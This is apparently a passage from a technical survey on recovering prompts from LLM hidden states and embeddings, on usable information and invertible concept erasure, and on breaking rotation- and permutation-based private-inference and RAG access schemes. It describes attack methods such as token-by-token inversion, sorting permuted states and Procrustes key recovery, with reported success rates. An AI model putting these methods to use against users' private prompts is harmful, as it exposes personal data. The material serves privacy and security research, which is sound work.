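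An attacker without the weights can learn from examples to map hidden states back to tokens. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, studied a volunteer network in which different participants run different layers. A participant can send prompts through the system and record the states that reach their computer. Luo et al. noticed that changing "dog" to "cat" in a sentence changes the state at that position a lot and the states at later positions only slightly. Each state therefore mostly reflects its own token, and a small classifier can learn to identify the token from the state alone.

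They gave this attacker three levels of resources.

- With unlimited queries and example texts similar to the victim's, the classifier named more than 90% of the tokens correctly at every layer they tested.
- With unlimited queries but texts of a different kind, accuracy dropped sharply. A classifier trained on Wikipedia text scored 98% on Wikipedia prompts at layer 32 of GPT-2, but 61% on a set of questions, about a quarter of whose tokens it had never seen. Adding made-up sequences that end in the missing tokens mostly solved this. On prompts with personal details, the improved classifier got 92% to 97% of the tokens right at the second layer of three decoder-only models, and 81% to 84% after the last.
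- With no example texts and as little as one query per vocabulary token, accuracy was above 50% in early layers but low in later ones.

### One vector for the whole text

All these attacks use one vector per token. The injectivity theorem implies that the last token's vector alone determines the prompt, but SIPIT can't recover the prompt from that vector because it can't confirm the first token until the rest are known. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

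Text embeddings raise a similar problem because they also compress a whole text into one vector. The theorem doesn't cover all of them, since some embedders aren't decoder-only models. Attackers have still had considerable success with trained guessers like the one that recovered almost half of the short health-related instructions. On general instructions of the same length, Elaasar and Lopes recovered 24.5% from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 18.5% from Mistral's embedder and 11.1% from the older GTR-base. Short pieces of code were the hardest to recover. The original version of the attack, published in 2023, recovered 92% of 32-token texts in its best setting. It used different texts and search settings, so the lower figures don't show that newer embeddings are safer.

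Most of the work in these attacks is preparation. Training the two models that attack text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, using a collection of 8.8 million web passages. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two newer attacks that need less preparation. ALGEN needs only a small number of leaked vectors, and Zero2Text needs neither leaked examples nor training in advance. For both, the attacker must be able to query the embedder.

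### What an invertible edit leaves in place

Let S be the prompt, X the last token's state and Z the state after an invertible edit. If the network gives every prompt its own state, the whole path from S to Z is invertible on the prompts that can occur. Then H(S|Z) = 0, so the edited state determines the prompt, and the theorem about invertible maps gives

I(Z;A) = I(X;A) = I(S;A).

The edited state carries as much information about the concept as the text itself. If a résumé contains the words "chairwoman of the student union", that fact can in principle be recovered from the edited state. When the résumé has only faint hints of the applicant's gender, the edited state carries those same hints. An edited state at an earlier position carries as much information about the concept as the text up to that point.

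An attacker who knows the edit can recover the input without inverting the edit. SIPIT works by comparing states, so the attacker can apply the edit to each candidate's state and compare the result with the edited state he observed. This adds one application of the edit per trial. An attacker who doesn't know the edit has to work it out first, and methods that protect states with secret rotations and permutations rely on this.

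A prompt can be hard to recover from a hidden state even when the state determines it. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small decoder on only about 880 examples, and the decoder was less accurate on states from deeper layers. The paper calls its results a lower bound on the vulnerability, since an attacker with more data or a model of the language could do better.

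How much of the input an attack recovers also depends on how success is measured. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) attacked the states after GPT-2's sixth layer and recovered 94.20% of the tokens, but only 13.71% of the 32-token documents without any error. Both figures come from the same reconstructions. If errors were independent across tokens, about 15% of the documents (0.942³²) would have none. The attacker used the public version of the first six layers, while the victim had trained them further. With the victim's own version, the attack recovered 20.23% of the documents from the same states.

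## Hiding a concept from an observer with limited means

Whether the attacks on hidden states succeeded depended on the attacker's time, data and access, even where the states determined the whole prompt. Mutual information does not account for these limits, but an invertible edit can lower a measure that does.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the observer may use. Each predictor q receives a representation, or no input at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for each concept value. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the lowest average loss that members of the family can reach or approach:

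H_V(A|X) = inf E[−log₂ q(A|X)],

where the infimum runs over all q in V. H_V(A|∅) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → A) = H_V(A|∅) − H_V(A|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals the mutual information. For linear regression with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, it equals the variance of the target times R², the share of that variance the regression explains.

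Xu and colleagues impose one condition on V, which they call optional ignorance. If a predictor in V can output certain probabilities, V must also contain a predictor that outputs them for every input. Seeing X therefore never makes the best available prediction worse, so usable information is never negative. It is zero whenever X and A are independent, but it can also be zero when they are dependent, which makes hiding possible.

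The notation uses an arrow because usable information is not symmetric. Cryptographers rely on functions h that are easy to compute but that, as far as anyone knows, no efficient method can reverse. For an observer limited to efficient methods, X provides far more usable information about h(X) than h(X) does about X.

In practice, researchers estimate usable information by subtracting a trained probe's cross-entropy from the entropy of the labels. Pimentel and colleagues use the same subtraction to bound mutual information. In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. They point out that a function that maps each sentence to a unique whole number preserves as much mutual information as BERT's vectors, even though BERT's vectors are more useful. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a network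 encodes a property.

Usable information is also easier to measure. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error for families of predictors that aren't too complex. For linear predictors with bounded weights, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

### Encrypted text

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two measures with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. RSA encrypts a number m as the remainder when mᵉ is divided by N, where e and N form the public key. With e = 3 and N = 33, the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 7 become 31, 26, 18 and 13. No two numbers from 0 to 32 share a ciphertext, so the map is invertible. Raising the ciphertext to the private exponent, here 7, and taking the remainder again recovers m.

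Anyone can undo this toy version with a table of 33 rows. In RSA-2048, N has 617 digits, and the best-known general way to decrypt without the private exponent is to factor N, which is far too slow at that size.

Let X be a text, A its topic and Z the encrypted text. Encryption is invertible, so I(Z;A) = I(X;A). But if V consists of ordinary language-processing models, they can do almost nothing with the ciphertext. Writing t for the decryption algorithm, Xu and colleagues summarize the situation as

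I_V(t(Z) → A) > I_V(Z → A) ≈ 0.

Decryption creates usable information, although no computation on Z can create mutual information. The data-processing inequality therefore fails for usable information. The inequality relies on the observer always being able to apply t to Z, which an observer can't do if their family V doesn't include decryption.

Ordinary data can also contain information that a limited observer struggles to use, and encryption is an extreme case. Xu and colleagues made videos of two handwritten digits moving by fixed rules, in which every pair of frames has the same mutual information. For a neural network that predicts one frame from another, nearby frames were more informative than distant ones. An algorithm based on usable information could order frames fewer than nine steps apart, but an algorithm based on mutual information could not.

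The later layers of a network can also restore usable information. An edit at layer 5 may prevent a linear probe there from detecting a concept, but layers 6 to 8 may then transform the representation so that a linear probe at layer 8 detects it easily. In i-RevNet, the image classifier with invertible layers, linear probes could distinguish the categories more easily at deeper layers.

### The closure rule

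An invertible edit f can't hide a concept from a family of probes V if, for every probe q in V, the family also contains the probe that first applies the inverse map g and then q.

1. Take any probe q for the original vectors. Applied to Z, the combined probe outputs q(A|g(Z)), which equals q(A|X) because g(Z) = X. Its loss is the same as that of q.
2. The best loss on Z is therefore no higher than the best loss on X, or H_V(A|Z) ≤ H_V(A|X).
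3. The edit doesn't affect predictors that receive no input, so H_V(A|∅) stays the same.

It follows that

I_V(Z → A) ≥ I_V(X → A).

Such an edit can't lower the family's usable information, though it may raise it, as decryption does. If V also contains every probe composed with f, the same argument works in the other direction, so the edit leaves usable information unchanged. The family of all functions satisfies both conditions, so the theorem about mutual information follows as a special case.

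### Why affine edits hide nothing from linear probes

Hewitt and colleagues use probes of the form softmax(Wx + c), where W is a matrix of weights, c a vector of constants and softmax a function that turns scores into probabilities. Apply such a probe after undoing the affine edit z = Mx + b, where M is an invertible matrix. The inverse is x = M⁻¹(z − b), so the scores become

Wx + c = (WM⁻¹)z + (c − WM⁻¹b).

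This is another linear probe, with different weights and constants. Linear probes can therefore absorb any invertible affine edit and its inverse. Translations, rotations, rescalings, full-rank whitening and shrinking a direction by 90% do not change the information that linear probes can use. A small neural network can also absorb these edits, because its first layer begins with an affine map.

The rule applies to probes fitted to the edited vectors. A probe fitted before the edit and then frozen is a family with one member, so it usually can't absorb the edit.

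It also assumes that the weights can take any value. After an edit that keeps a tenth of the component along a direction, the new probe needs ten times the weight on that direction to make the same predictions. Researchers often add a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss, and the penalty on that weight grows a hundredfold. Training may then produce smaller weights and less confident predictions, so the edit can appear to have removed information when it hasn't. Rotations don't cause this problem because they leave the length of the weight vectors unchanged.

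Limits on a probe's weights can also keep its loss high even when its accuracy is perfect. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe a probe that always gives the right answer a probability just above one half. If that probability is 51%, the probe's cross-entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin flip, but its accuracy is 100%.

Some common families of decision rules can't compensate for even a rotation. For example, a rule limited to one coordinate can detect a concept stored in that coordinate, but a 45-degree rotation spreads the concept over two coordinates.

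### A nonlinear edit that defeats every linear probe

Let s and n be independent variables, each equal to 1 or −1 with probability one half. The original representation is (s, n), the concept is s, and the edit turns (s, n) into (sn, n).

| s | n | Original vector | Edited vector | Product of the edited coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
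| −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | −1 |

The edit is its own inverse on these four points, because applying it twice gives (sn · n, n), which equals (s, n) since n² = 1. Mutual information with the concept is 1 bit before and after the edit. Before the edit, a linear probe can read s from the first coordinate. Afterwards, the two points with s = 1 lie at opposite corners of a square, as do the two points with s = −1, and both pairs have the mean (0, 0).

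*LEACE* defines a concept as linearly guarded if no affine predictor, such as a linear probe, can predict it better than a constant guess under any convex loss. It proves that this holds if and only if all classes have the same mean vector. A loss is convex if the average loss for two scores is never lower than the loss for their average, as is true of squared error and cross-entropy.

To see the proof on the four points, suppose a linear probe gives the edited vector (z₁, z₂) the score b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. The points with s = 1 get the scores b + w₁ + w₂ and b − w₁ − w₂, which average to b. The points with s = −1 get b − w₁ + w₂ and b + w₁ − w₂, which also average to b. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on each class is at least the loss of the constant score b. So no linear probe can do better than a constant score, and the information that linear probes can use has fallen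 from 1 bit to 0.

The closure rule explains why the edit works. Undoing the edit requires the product z₁z₂, and a linear probe can't multiply two coordinates. A probe that can multiply them recovers s without error. A small neural network with two ReLU units can also do this by computing |z₁ + z₂|, which is 2 when s = 1 and 0 when s = −1.

The observer may not even need a nonlinear probe. Suppose s stands for gender and n for profession, as in the four biographies. The first edited coordinate is s for people with n = 1 and −s for people with n = −1, so someone who screens only nurses can read gender from that coordinate alone. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) checks for this kind of leak by fitting a separate linear probe within each class of the main task. The paper also uses a nonlinear probe and cautions that a low linear score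 does not guarantee complete removal.

### Three out of four

A linear classifier can still do better than chance on the edited points. If it predicts s = 1 when z₁ + z₂ > 1 and s = −1 otherwise, it misclassifies only (−1, −1) and has an accuracy of 75%.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy corresponds to a loss of 1 for every mistake and 0 for every correct answer, which isn't convex. A convex loss penalizes a confident mistake more than a narrow one. With the score z₁ + z₂ − 1, the classifier gets three points right by a margin of 1 and the fourth wrong by 3. If a logistic function turns these scores into probabilities, the cross-entropy is about 1.44 bits, worse than the 1 bit of a constant guess. Smaller weights bring the cross-entropy closer to 1 bit but never below it.

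Guardedness doesn't prevent a score from ranking one class above the other, either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that classes with equal means can still differ under AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. If one class has the scores 1, 1, 1 and −3 and every member of the other scores 0, both means are 0, but the member of the first class ranks higher in 75% of pairs.

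The classifier's answers can also be the input to another model. The answer is s = 1 only for the point (1, 1), so it shows whether the vector was that point. By the earlier calculation, this provides about 0.311 bits about the concept. A linear model can use this information, although it could not use any information about the concept in the edited vectors themselves.

Ravfogel and colleagues show that a classifier with more than two classes can recover all of the information about a concept. A four-class softmax classifier can learn which quadrant a point lies in, and a second linear model can then assign the right concept value to each quadrant. They tested this on BERT's vectors for short biographies, after a projection had left linear probes for gender at most 2% better than always guessing the more common gender. They trained a softmax classifier with four to eight classes together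 with a second model to predict gender, and the pair recovered nearly all of the gender information.

This was a deliberate search for leaks, and ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked much less in the same study. But a résumé-screening system usually has more than two categories, so a guarantee about linear probes doesn't carry over to its decisions.

### The case for hiding

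One can object that mutual information is the wrong standard because nobody has unlimited computation. Encrypted messages keep all their mutual information with the sender's plans, yet governments and banks rely on them. According to Xu and colleagues, Shannon found that perfect secrecy is essentially impossible against an observer with unlimited resources, which led cryptographers to study observers with limited resources.

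For a screening system, the relevant observer is one particular model. *LEACE* argues that if no predictor in V can predict the concept better than a constant guess, the model can't use the concept either, provided V is expressive enough relative to the model. It also cites research suggesting that networks encode many features linearly, so guarding against linear predictors may be enough. Invertible hiding also has the advantage that it can't destroy useful information by mistake, because it discards nothing.

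The weakest part of this case is the proviso about V, because linear predictors aren't expressive enough to stand in for a transformer's later layers. Those layers contain nonlinear networks that can approximate the product in the (sn, n) example. A trained network might not compute that product, but the edit doesn't prevent it from doing so.

A larger family of probes doesn't solve the problem if the edit's designer trains against that family alone. On three datasets common in fairness research, Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then tried to recover it with other families. The representations hid the attribute well from the family used in training, but other families usually extracted more information about it. Simai and colleagues likewise describe erasure by nonlinear adversaries as often incomplete and the training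 as unstable.

### What cryptography adds

Cryptographers argue that a message is safe by proving that reading it would also solve a problem that people have long failed to solve, rather than by pointing to a few attackers who failed to read it. Alexi, Chor and colleagues (1988), in *On the hardness of the least-significant bits*, proved such a result for the single bit that determines whether an RSA-encrypted number is odd or even. They showed how to turn any efficient method that guesses this bit from the ciphertext noticeably better than a coin flip into an efficient method for recovering the whole number. Håstad and Näslund, in *The Security of all RSA and Discrete Log Bits*, extended this to every individual bit of the message.

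If the concept is one of these bits, the result applies to every efficient observer, including those using probes not yet invented, but it assumes that RSA is hard to break. *LEACE* mentions the related possibility that a representation could already encode a concept cryptographically, so that no efficient observer could decode it.

Theories of limited observers now include such guarantees. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) studies pseudorandom generators, programs that expand a short random seed into a long string. The string can't have more entropy than the seed. But the paper proves that if the generator is secure, an observer limited to efficient methods faces nearly as much uncertainty as with a truly random string.

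Nobody has shown that reading the concept from the output of a learned invertible edit would require solving a hard problem, and the design of these edits often makes that unlikely. A one-way function must be easy to compute but hard to invert. In networks like i-RevNet, inverting a block takes about as much computation as running it forwards, so anyone who has the edit's parameters can undo it. Even if the inverse is hard to compute, an observer who knows the edit can apply it to guessed inputs and compare the results with the actual output, as in the attacks on hidden states. The same method works against basic RSA when there are few possible messages, and practical encryption adds randomness to prevent it.

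Erasure, unlike encryption, must also leave other information readable. Encrypting the whole representation would hide gender, but it would hide the profession too. The edit has to keep the profession readable without leaving any clue to gender in the readable part, and finding all those clues is the original problem. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting a concept against general nonlinear observers without destroying the rest is intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

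Hardness assumptions can fail too. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (bloomingbit, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that RSA-2048 is not broken. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards in the same week, and that independent cryptographers consider the attack impractical.

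The joint statement describes the weaknesses as having "always existed". Ciphertexts affected by them were never as safe as they seemed, and the same could be true of a stored representation whose hidden concept no probe has yet recovered. RSA has at least withstood decades of attempts to break it, whereas a learned edit has typically been tested with only a handful of probes, often chosen by its designers.

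If no one should ever read a concept, there is little reason to hide it rather than delete it, even with a proof that it would be hard to recover. Suppose an edit could separate gender from everything else and encrypt it. Deleting the ciphertext would then be simpler and safer than keeping it, and no other information would be lost. Keeping it makes sense only if someone is meant to recover the concept later, and that person would need a key.

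## Secret rotations, permutations and keys

The theorem about invertible edits assumes one fixed map. As the example with two coin flips showed, an invertible map drawn at random can remove information for anyone who lacks the key (the record of which map was drawn).

### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is a cipher that works this way. Number the four biographies 0 to 3, draw a key K from 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and publish

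Z = X + K mod 4,

where "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4. For any fixed key this is a bijection, and subtracting the key undoes it. But someone who sees Z = 2 without the key can't rule out any biography. Number 0 with key 2, number 1 with key 1, number 2 with key 0 and number 3 with key 3 all give this output, and each key is equally likely. Z is therefore independent of X, so I(Z;X) = 0 and I(Z;A) = 0. Claude Shannon's 1949 theory of secrecy systems calls this perfect secrecy, and it holds however much computing power the observer has.

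The theorem's proof needs a function g that recovers X from Z alone. Here the inverse also needs K, so that step fails. The size of the loss follows from the same kind of calculation as before. If the key is independent of X and A, someone with both Z and K can undo the edit, so I(Z,K;A) = I(X;A). Subtracting what Z reveals by itself leaves

I(X;A) − I(Z;A) = I(K;A|Z) ≤ H(K).

A secret key can remove no more bits than it contains. Hiding everything in X therefore requires a key of at least H(X) bits, which is why perfect secrecy is rarely practical.

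Hiding only the gender takes a single random bit, such as a fair coin toss. On heads, the biography stays the same, and on tails, it is swapped for the one with the same profession and the other gender. The output still shows the profession, but each gender is equally likely given the output. Anyone with a record of the toss can restore the gender. If no record remains, the gender can't be recovered, just as if it had been deleted.

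Suppose an organisation uses the same coin toss for 100 biographies of people whose genders are independent. The genders hold 100 bits and the key holds one, so the published list still carries at least 99 bits about the genders. The list shows which people have the same gender, so learning one person's gender reveals the other 99.

### What a single use reveals

Some systems for running language models privately use one-time pads. *PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses additive secret sharing for the linear steps of a model. To share a private number x, one party holds a random number r and another holds x − r. Both shares are whole numbers modulo some large number, so each on its own is uniformly random whatever x is. This would be impossible on the full real line, which has no uniform distribution. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but computing nonlinear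 functions is slow.

Designers have therefore looked for secret maps that a network can compute with directly, mainly rotations and permutations. How much these hide depends on where the key can send a given input. Mathematicians call the set of possible destinations the input's orbit. If the maps form a group and the key is uniform, the output is equally likely to be anywhere in the orbit. It then reveals which orbit the input came from and nothing else:

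I(Z;A) = I(orbit of X; A).

| Secret map | What it reveals about one vector | What it reveals about several vectors under one key |
|---|---|---|
| Shift modulo N | Nothing | The differences between them |
| Rotation or reflection | Its length | All lengths, distances and inner products |
| Permutation of coordinates | Its values, without their order | Also which values share a coordinate |

Rotations and reflections are the maps whose matrix U is orthogonal, meaning that UᵀU is the identity. They preserve inner products because (Ux)ᵀ(Uy) = xᵀUᵀUy = xᵀy.

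Even a fresh rotation for every vector can remove no information about gender. The four points used earlier, (1, 1), (2, −1), (3, 2) and (4, 0), have lengths of about 1.41, 2.24, 3.61 and 4, and rotation doesn't change them. An observer who sees a single rotated point can measure its length and identify the biography, even though the key could be any of infinitely many angles.

### Recovering a reused rotation

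When many vectors share one rotation, an observer who knows some originals can calculate the rotation itself. Let x₁, …, xₙ be known originals and z₁, …, zₙ their rotated versions. The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks for the orthogonal matrix U that minimizes

Σ ‖Uxᵢ − zᵢ‖².

Since U doesn't change lengths, this is the same as maximizing Σ zᵢᵀUxᵢ. If the matrix M = Σ zᵢxᵢᵀ has the singular value decomposition M = LSRᵀ, where L and R are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries, then the best U is LRᵀ. Without noise, d linearly independent pairs determine a rotation of d-dimensional vectors exactly, so two pairs are enough for the points in the plane.

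In the 2000s, researchers in data mining proposed publishing rotated tables of personal records, because clustering and nearest-neighbour classification depend only on distances, which rotation preserves. Others soon showed that a few known records could expose the rest. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) extends these attacks to document databases for language models.

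Independent component analysis (ICA) can undo a rotation without known records if the original columns are statistically independent and at most one of them follows a bell curve. For example, points from two independent columns with uniformly distributed values fill a square. A rotation tilts the square, and turning it upright recovers the columns, apart from their order and signs. If both columns follow the same bell curve, the points form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so ICA can't determine the rotation.

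An observer may also know how the original vectors are distributed, since many embedding models are public. They can embed their own texts and search for the rotation that best aligns the two sets of vectors. Nouyep and colleagues note that unsupervised methods can align embedding spaces without any pairs, so known pairs are enough to learn a secret map but aren't required. This approach needs a set of vectors without rotational symmetry. The four points are an easy case because their lengths all differ.

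### Permuted hidden states

Many nonlinear functions treat each coordinate of a vector separately, so applying one to a shuffled vector and then restoring the order gives the right result. PermLLM uses this to avoid slow cryptographic steps, and generates a token in about three seconds with a model of 6 billion parameters, where earlier cryptographic systems took minutes. Zheng and colleagues accept that permutation gives no information-theoretic security, but they consider it safe in practice because thousands of elements have "an almost infinite number" of orderings. In *CENTAUR*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024) similarly calculate for their own scheme that a vector with 1,280 coordinates has 1280! orderings, or about 2 to the power of 11,372.

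An attacker can recover the text without finding the key, so the number of possible orderings doesn't protect it. Sorting the coordinates gives the same result whatever their order, so (3, −1, 2) and (2, 3, −1) both become (−1, 2, 3). *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) combines sorting with a token-by-token search like SIPIT's. It compares each candidate's sorted state with the sorted observed state.

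PermLLM also shuffles the order of the token positions, but this helps little. In a decoder-only model, exactly one state depends on only the first token, exactly one depends on only the first two, and so on. The attacker can therefore recover the order during the search by comparing each candidate with all the remaining states.

Thomas and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With both kinds of shuffling applied, they recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of the prompts exactly, depending on the model and layer. Different prompts almost always had distinguishable orbits, even with the small random errors of parallel hardware.

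The tests run by Centaur's designers are weak evidence of its safety against an attacker who sorts the coordinates first, because none of the attacks they used was built to ignore coordinate order. They ran three existing reconstruction attacks on BERT and GPT-2 and measured the overlap between the reconstructed and original texts with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words the two texts have in common. The average scores were 38% to 91% on unpermuted states and 0.4% to 6.4% on permuted ones, about as low as for random guesses.

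Luo and colleagues also cite a theorem that a randomly projected and permuted vector has, on average, a lower distance correlation (a measure of statistical dependence) with the original than a random one-dimensional projection does. Thomas and colleagues reply that a single number may be enough to identify a vector, as it was for the four biographies. They add that two variables with a low distance correlation can be easier to reconstruct from each other than two with a high one.

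Their results threaten some of these schemes more than others. They attacked permuted states directly, not a running copy of PermLLM or Centaur. In PermLLM, the user, who already knows the prompt, sees the shuffled values, while the provider sees only random shares. So the attack refutes the claim that shuffled states are safe to reveal, but it doesn't by itself give the provider the user's text. In Centaur, the cloud platform sees the shuffled values, which is a more serious problem, although it must first reconstruct the table of token embeddings. The search also requires each state to depend only on earlier tokens, so it doesn't apply to BERT.

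Adding a little noise changed the attack's results. Thomas and colleagues repeated the attack on Gemma with several modifications and measured the model's performance on LiveBench, a broad test of reasoning, language and mathematics. The table gives the ROUGE-L score at the most vulnerable layer. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

| Modification | Unpermuted states | Coordinates and positions permuted | LiveBench score relative to the original |
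|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of size 0.01 on the embeddings | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise of size 0.1 on the embeddings | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

The smaller amount of noise did almost nothing by itself, but together with permutation it defeated the attack with no measurable downside. Thomas and colleagues warn that an improved attack might still succeed. Their conference paper, *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), reports that the attack remains effective against various defences based on permutation and noise. The paper proposes an alternative, Cascade, which splits the prompt's tokens among several parties.

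### Rotating the model along with the data

For a server to compute with rotated vectors, its weights have to match the rotation, so an observer can study the weights as well as the vectors. STIP, an earlier permutation scheme, gives the server a weight matrix W′ = πᵀW, where π is the secret permutation. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, point out that if the original weights W are public, anyone can recover π by comparing the two matrices.

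ConjFormer, from Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, tries to prevent this. The user turns each embedding x into Ux with a secret orthogonal matrix and replaces each weight matrix W by OWUᵀ, where O is another secret orthogonal matrix. The server then computes

(OWUᵀ)(Ux) = OWx,

which is the correct result in rotated form. To make this work throughout a transformer, the designers only had to replace its normalization layers with a version that commutes with rotations. The user rotates the final output back and chooses the next token.

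The server can still see the lengths of the vectors, the distances between them, repeated tokens and the attention logits (the scores that determine how much each token draws on the others). Different tokens usually have embeddings of different lengths, so if the embedding table is public and unchanged, matching lengths alone identifies nearly 100% of the tokens. ConjFormer's users therefore have to fine-tune the model first and keep the new embedding table secret.

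Fine-tuning also makes the rotation harder to recover. Within one layer, the matrices that compute queries and keys for attention become OW_QUᵀ and OW_KUᵀ. Multiplying the transpose of the key matrix by the query matrix cancels O and leaves U(W_KᵀW_Q)Uᵀ. If the original weights are public, every layer provides an equation for the same unknown U. Yukhimchuk and colleagues tried to solve these equations jointly, and their attack got weaker as fine-tuning moved the private weights away from the public ones.

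On the fine-tuned models without rotation, a simple nearest-neighbour search placed the right token among its top ten guesses for 36% to 39% of tokens in three GPT-2 models and 17% in Llama 3.2 1B. With rotation, the best attack reached 1.3%. This large improvement came from combining a secret rotation with secret fine-tuning, which used a learning rate deliberately high enough to change the weights. The attacker also had no known pairs in these experiments, and Yukhimchuk and colleagues acknowledge that known texts or a reused key may allow stronger attacks.

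*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AloePri, a system that hides the tokens instead of their vectors. AloePri replaces every token in the vocabulary with another according to a secret permutation, and rearranges the model's embedding table and output layer to match. Invertible matrices and Gaussian noise in the weights make the permutation harder to find. Without the matrices and noise, the scheme would be a substitution cipher, in which a token always gets the same replacement, so common tokens stay common and repetitions remain visible. Lin and colleagues' tests included an attack based on token frequencies, and they report that attackers recovered fewer than 5% of tokens from a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters. The model's accuracy fell by between 0% and 3.5%.

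None of these methods stops the model itself from using a concept. ConjFormer's output is the same with any rotation, so a résumé-screening model that relies on gender will still rely on it. The rotation hides applicants' gender from the company that owns the server, which protects their privacy but doesn't make the screening fairer.

### Mixing tokens with a new key every time

GELO never uses a key twice. It keeps the prompt in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the cloud provider can't read, and sends only large matrix multiplications to ordinary processors. Let each row of the matrix H be the hidden state of one token. The trusted part draws a random invertible matrix A, sends U = AH and receives UW, where W holds the public weights. It then computes

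A⁻¹(AHW) = HW.

Each row of U mixes all the tokens in the batch, which may come from several users. Using a new A for every batch prevents an observer from combining batches to estimate it. If A were fixed, an observer could do this with ICA.

If A is orthogonal, the observer can compute UᵀU = HᵀAᵀAH = HᵀH. This shows how the states' coordinates vary together, but doesn't give the individual states. Belikov and Fedotov suggest either choosing a non-orthogonal A or adding "shield" rows of random numbers before mixing. With shield rows S, the observer learns only the sum HᵀH + SᵀS.

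They tested ICA and related methods on hidden states from Llama-2-7B and measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the recovered vector points in the right direction. When shield rows made up 5% of the batch and were at most as long as ordinary states, the top 5% of recovered vectors in batches of 256 or more had similarities of at least 0.97 to 0.99. With shield rows ten times as long, that minimum fell below 0.28.

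Trained attackers did better at the easier task of identifying which texts were in a batch. Given the mixed rows from new batches, a transformer assigned the right texts about 82% of the probability with weak shielding, and 39% to 50% with Gaussian shield rows at ten times the normal length. Chance would give them 6.25%. Recovering individual states was harder, and success depended on how many texts shared the batch. The attack was close to chance in the most mixed batches, but reached 41% with four texts of 64 tokens each and moderate shielding, where chance was about 6.5%.

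Neither remedy prevents another leak. Because A is invertible, every original state is a weighted sum of the rows of U. Someone who knows the model can compute the state that a guessed prompt would produce and check whether it is such a sum. If the batch has fewer rows than the states have coordinates (4,096 in this model), an unrelated vector will almost never pass this test in exact arithmetic. Shield rows let more vectors pass, but the original states still pass too. Rounding makes the test less reliable, and guessing is harder when GELO skips the first layers, as its designers recommend. Their analysis, which they describe as "not a cryptographic proof", argues that many different H could have produced the same U, but it doesn't account for how few of those H come from actual text.

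### Secret maps for document databases

Companies often store embeddings of their documents so that a language model can look up relevant passages. Some recent designs give each access policy its own secret map, which the system applies to the embeddings of documents under that policy and of authorized users' queries. A query embedding transformed with the wrong map is then far from those of the documents the user isn't allowed to see.

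Nouyep and colleagues tested three published mechanisms of this kind with embeddings of 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions:

- Trans-RAG uses a secret rotation for each policy, with noise and a mild nonlinear function.
- Key-parametrized augmentation uses one rotation for all policies and appends a secret vector for each policy.
- An encryption scheme that preserves comparisons of distances shuffles and rescales the coordinates, then adds noise.

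All three kept the policies completely separate. In a collection of medical documents under nine policies, no query retrieved an unauthorized passage, whereas every query did without protection.

They were much worse at keeping the embeddings secret. The attacker in this test was a user who, with help from the cloud provider, had obtained pairs of original and protected embeddings from the target policy. With only 200 to 400 pairs, a linear map fitted by ordinary least squares reproduced at least 80% of the top ten search results. This method also works when the embeddings have been rescaled. The number of pairs needed hardly grew with the dimension. Recovering a rotation exactly in 1,024 dimensions would take about 1,024 pairs, but real embeddings are concentrated in far fewer directions. For the largest embedder, 291 directions held 90% of the variance.

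Forging a query that works under someone else's policy usually took more pairs. The two mechanisms with a separate secret map for each policy required between 500 and 1,800. The shared rotation was easier to exploit because users can learn it from their own documents, and then need only one pair from the target policy to find that policy's secret vector.

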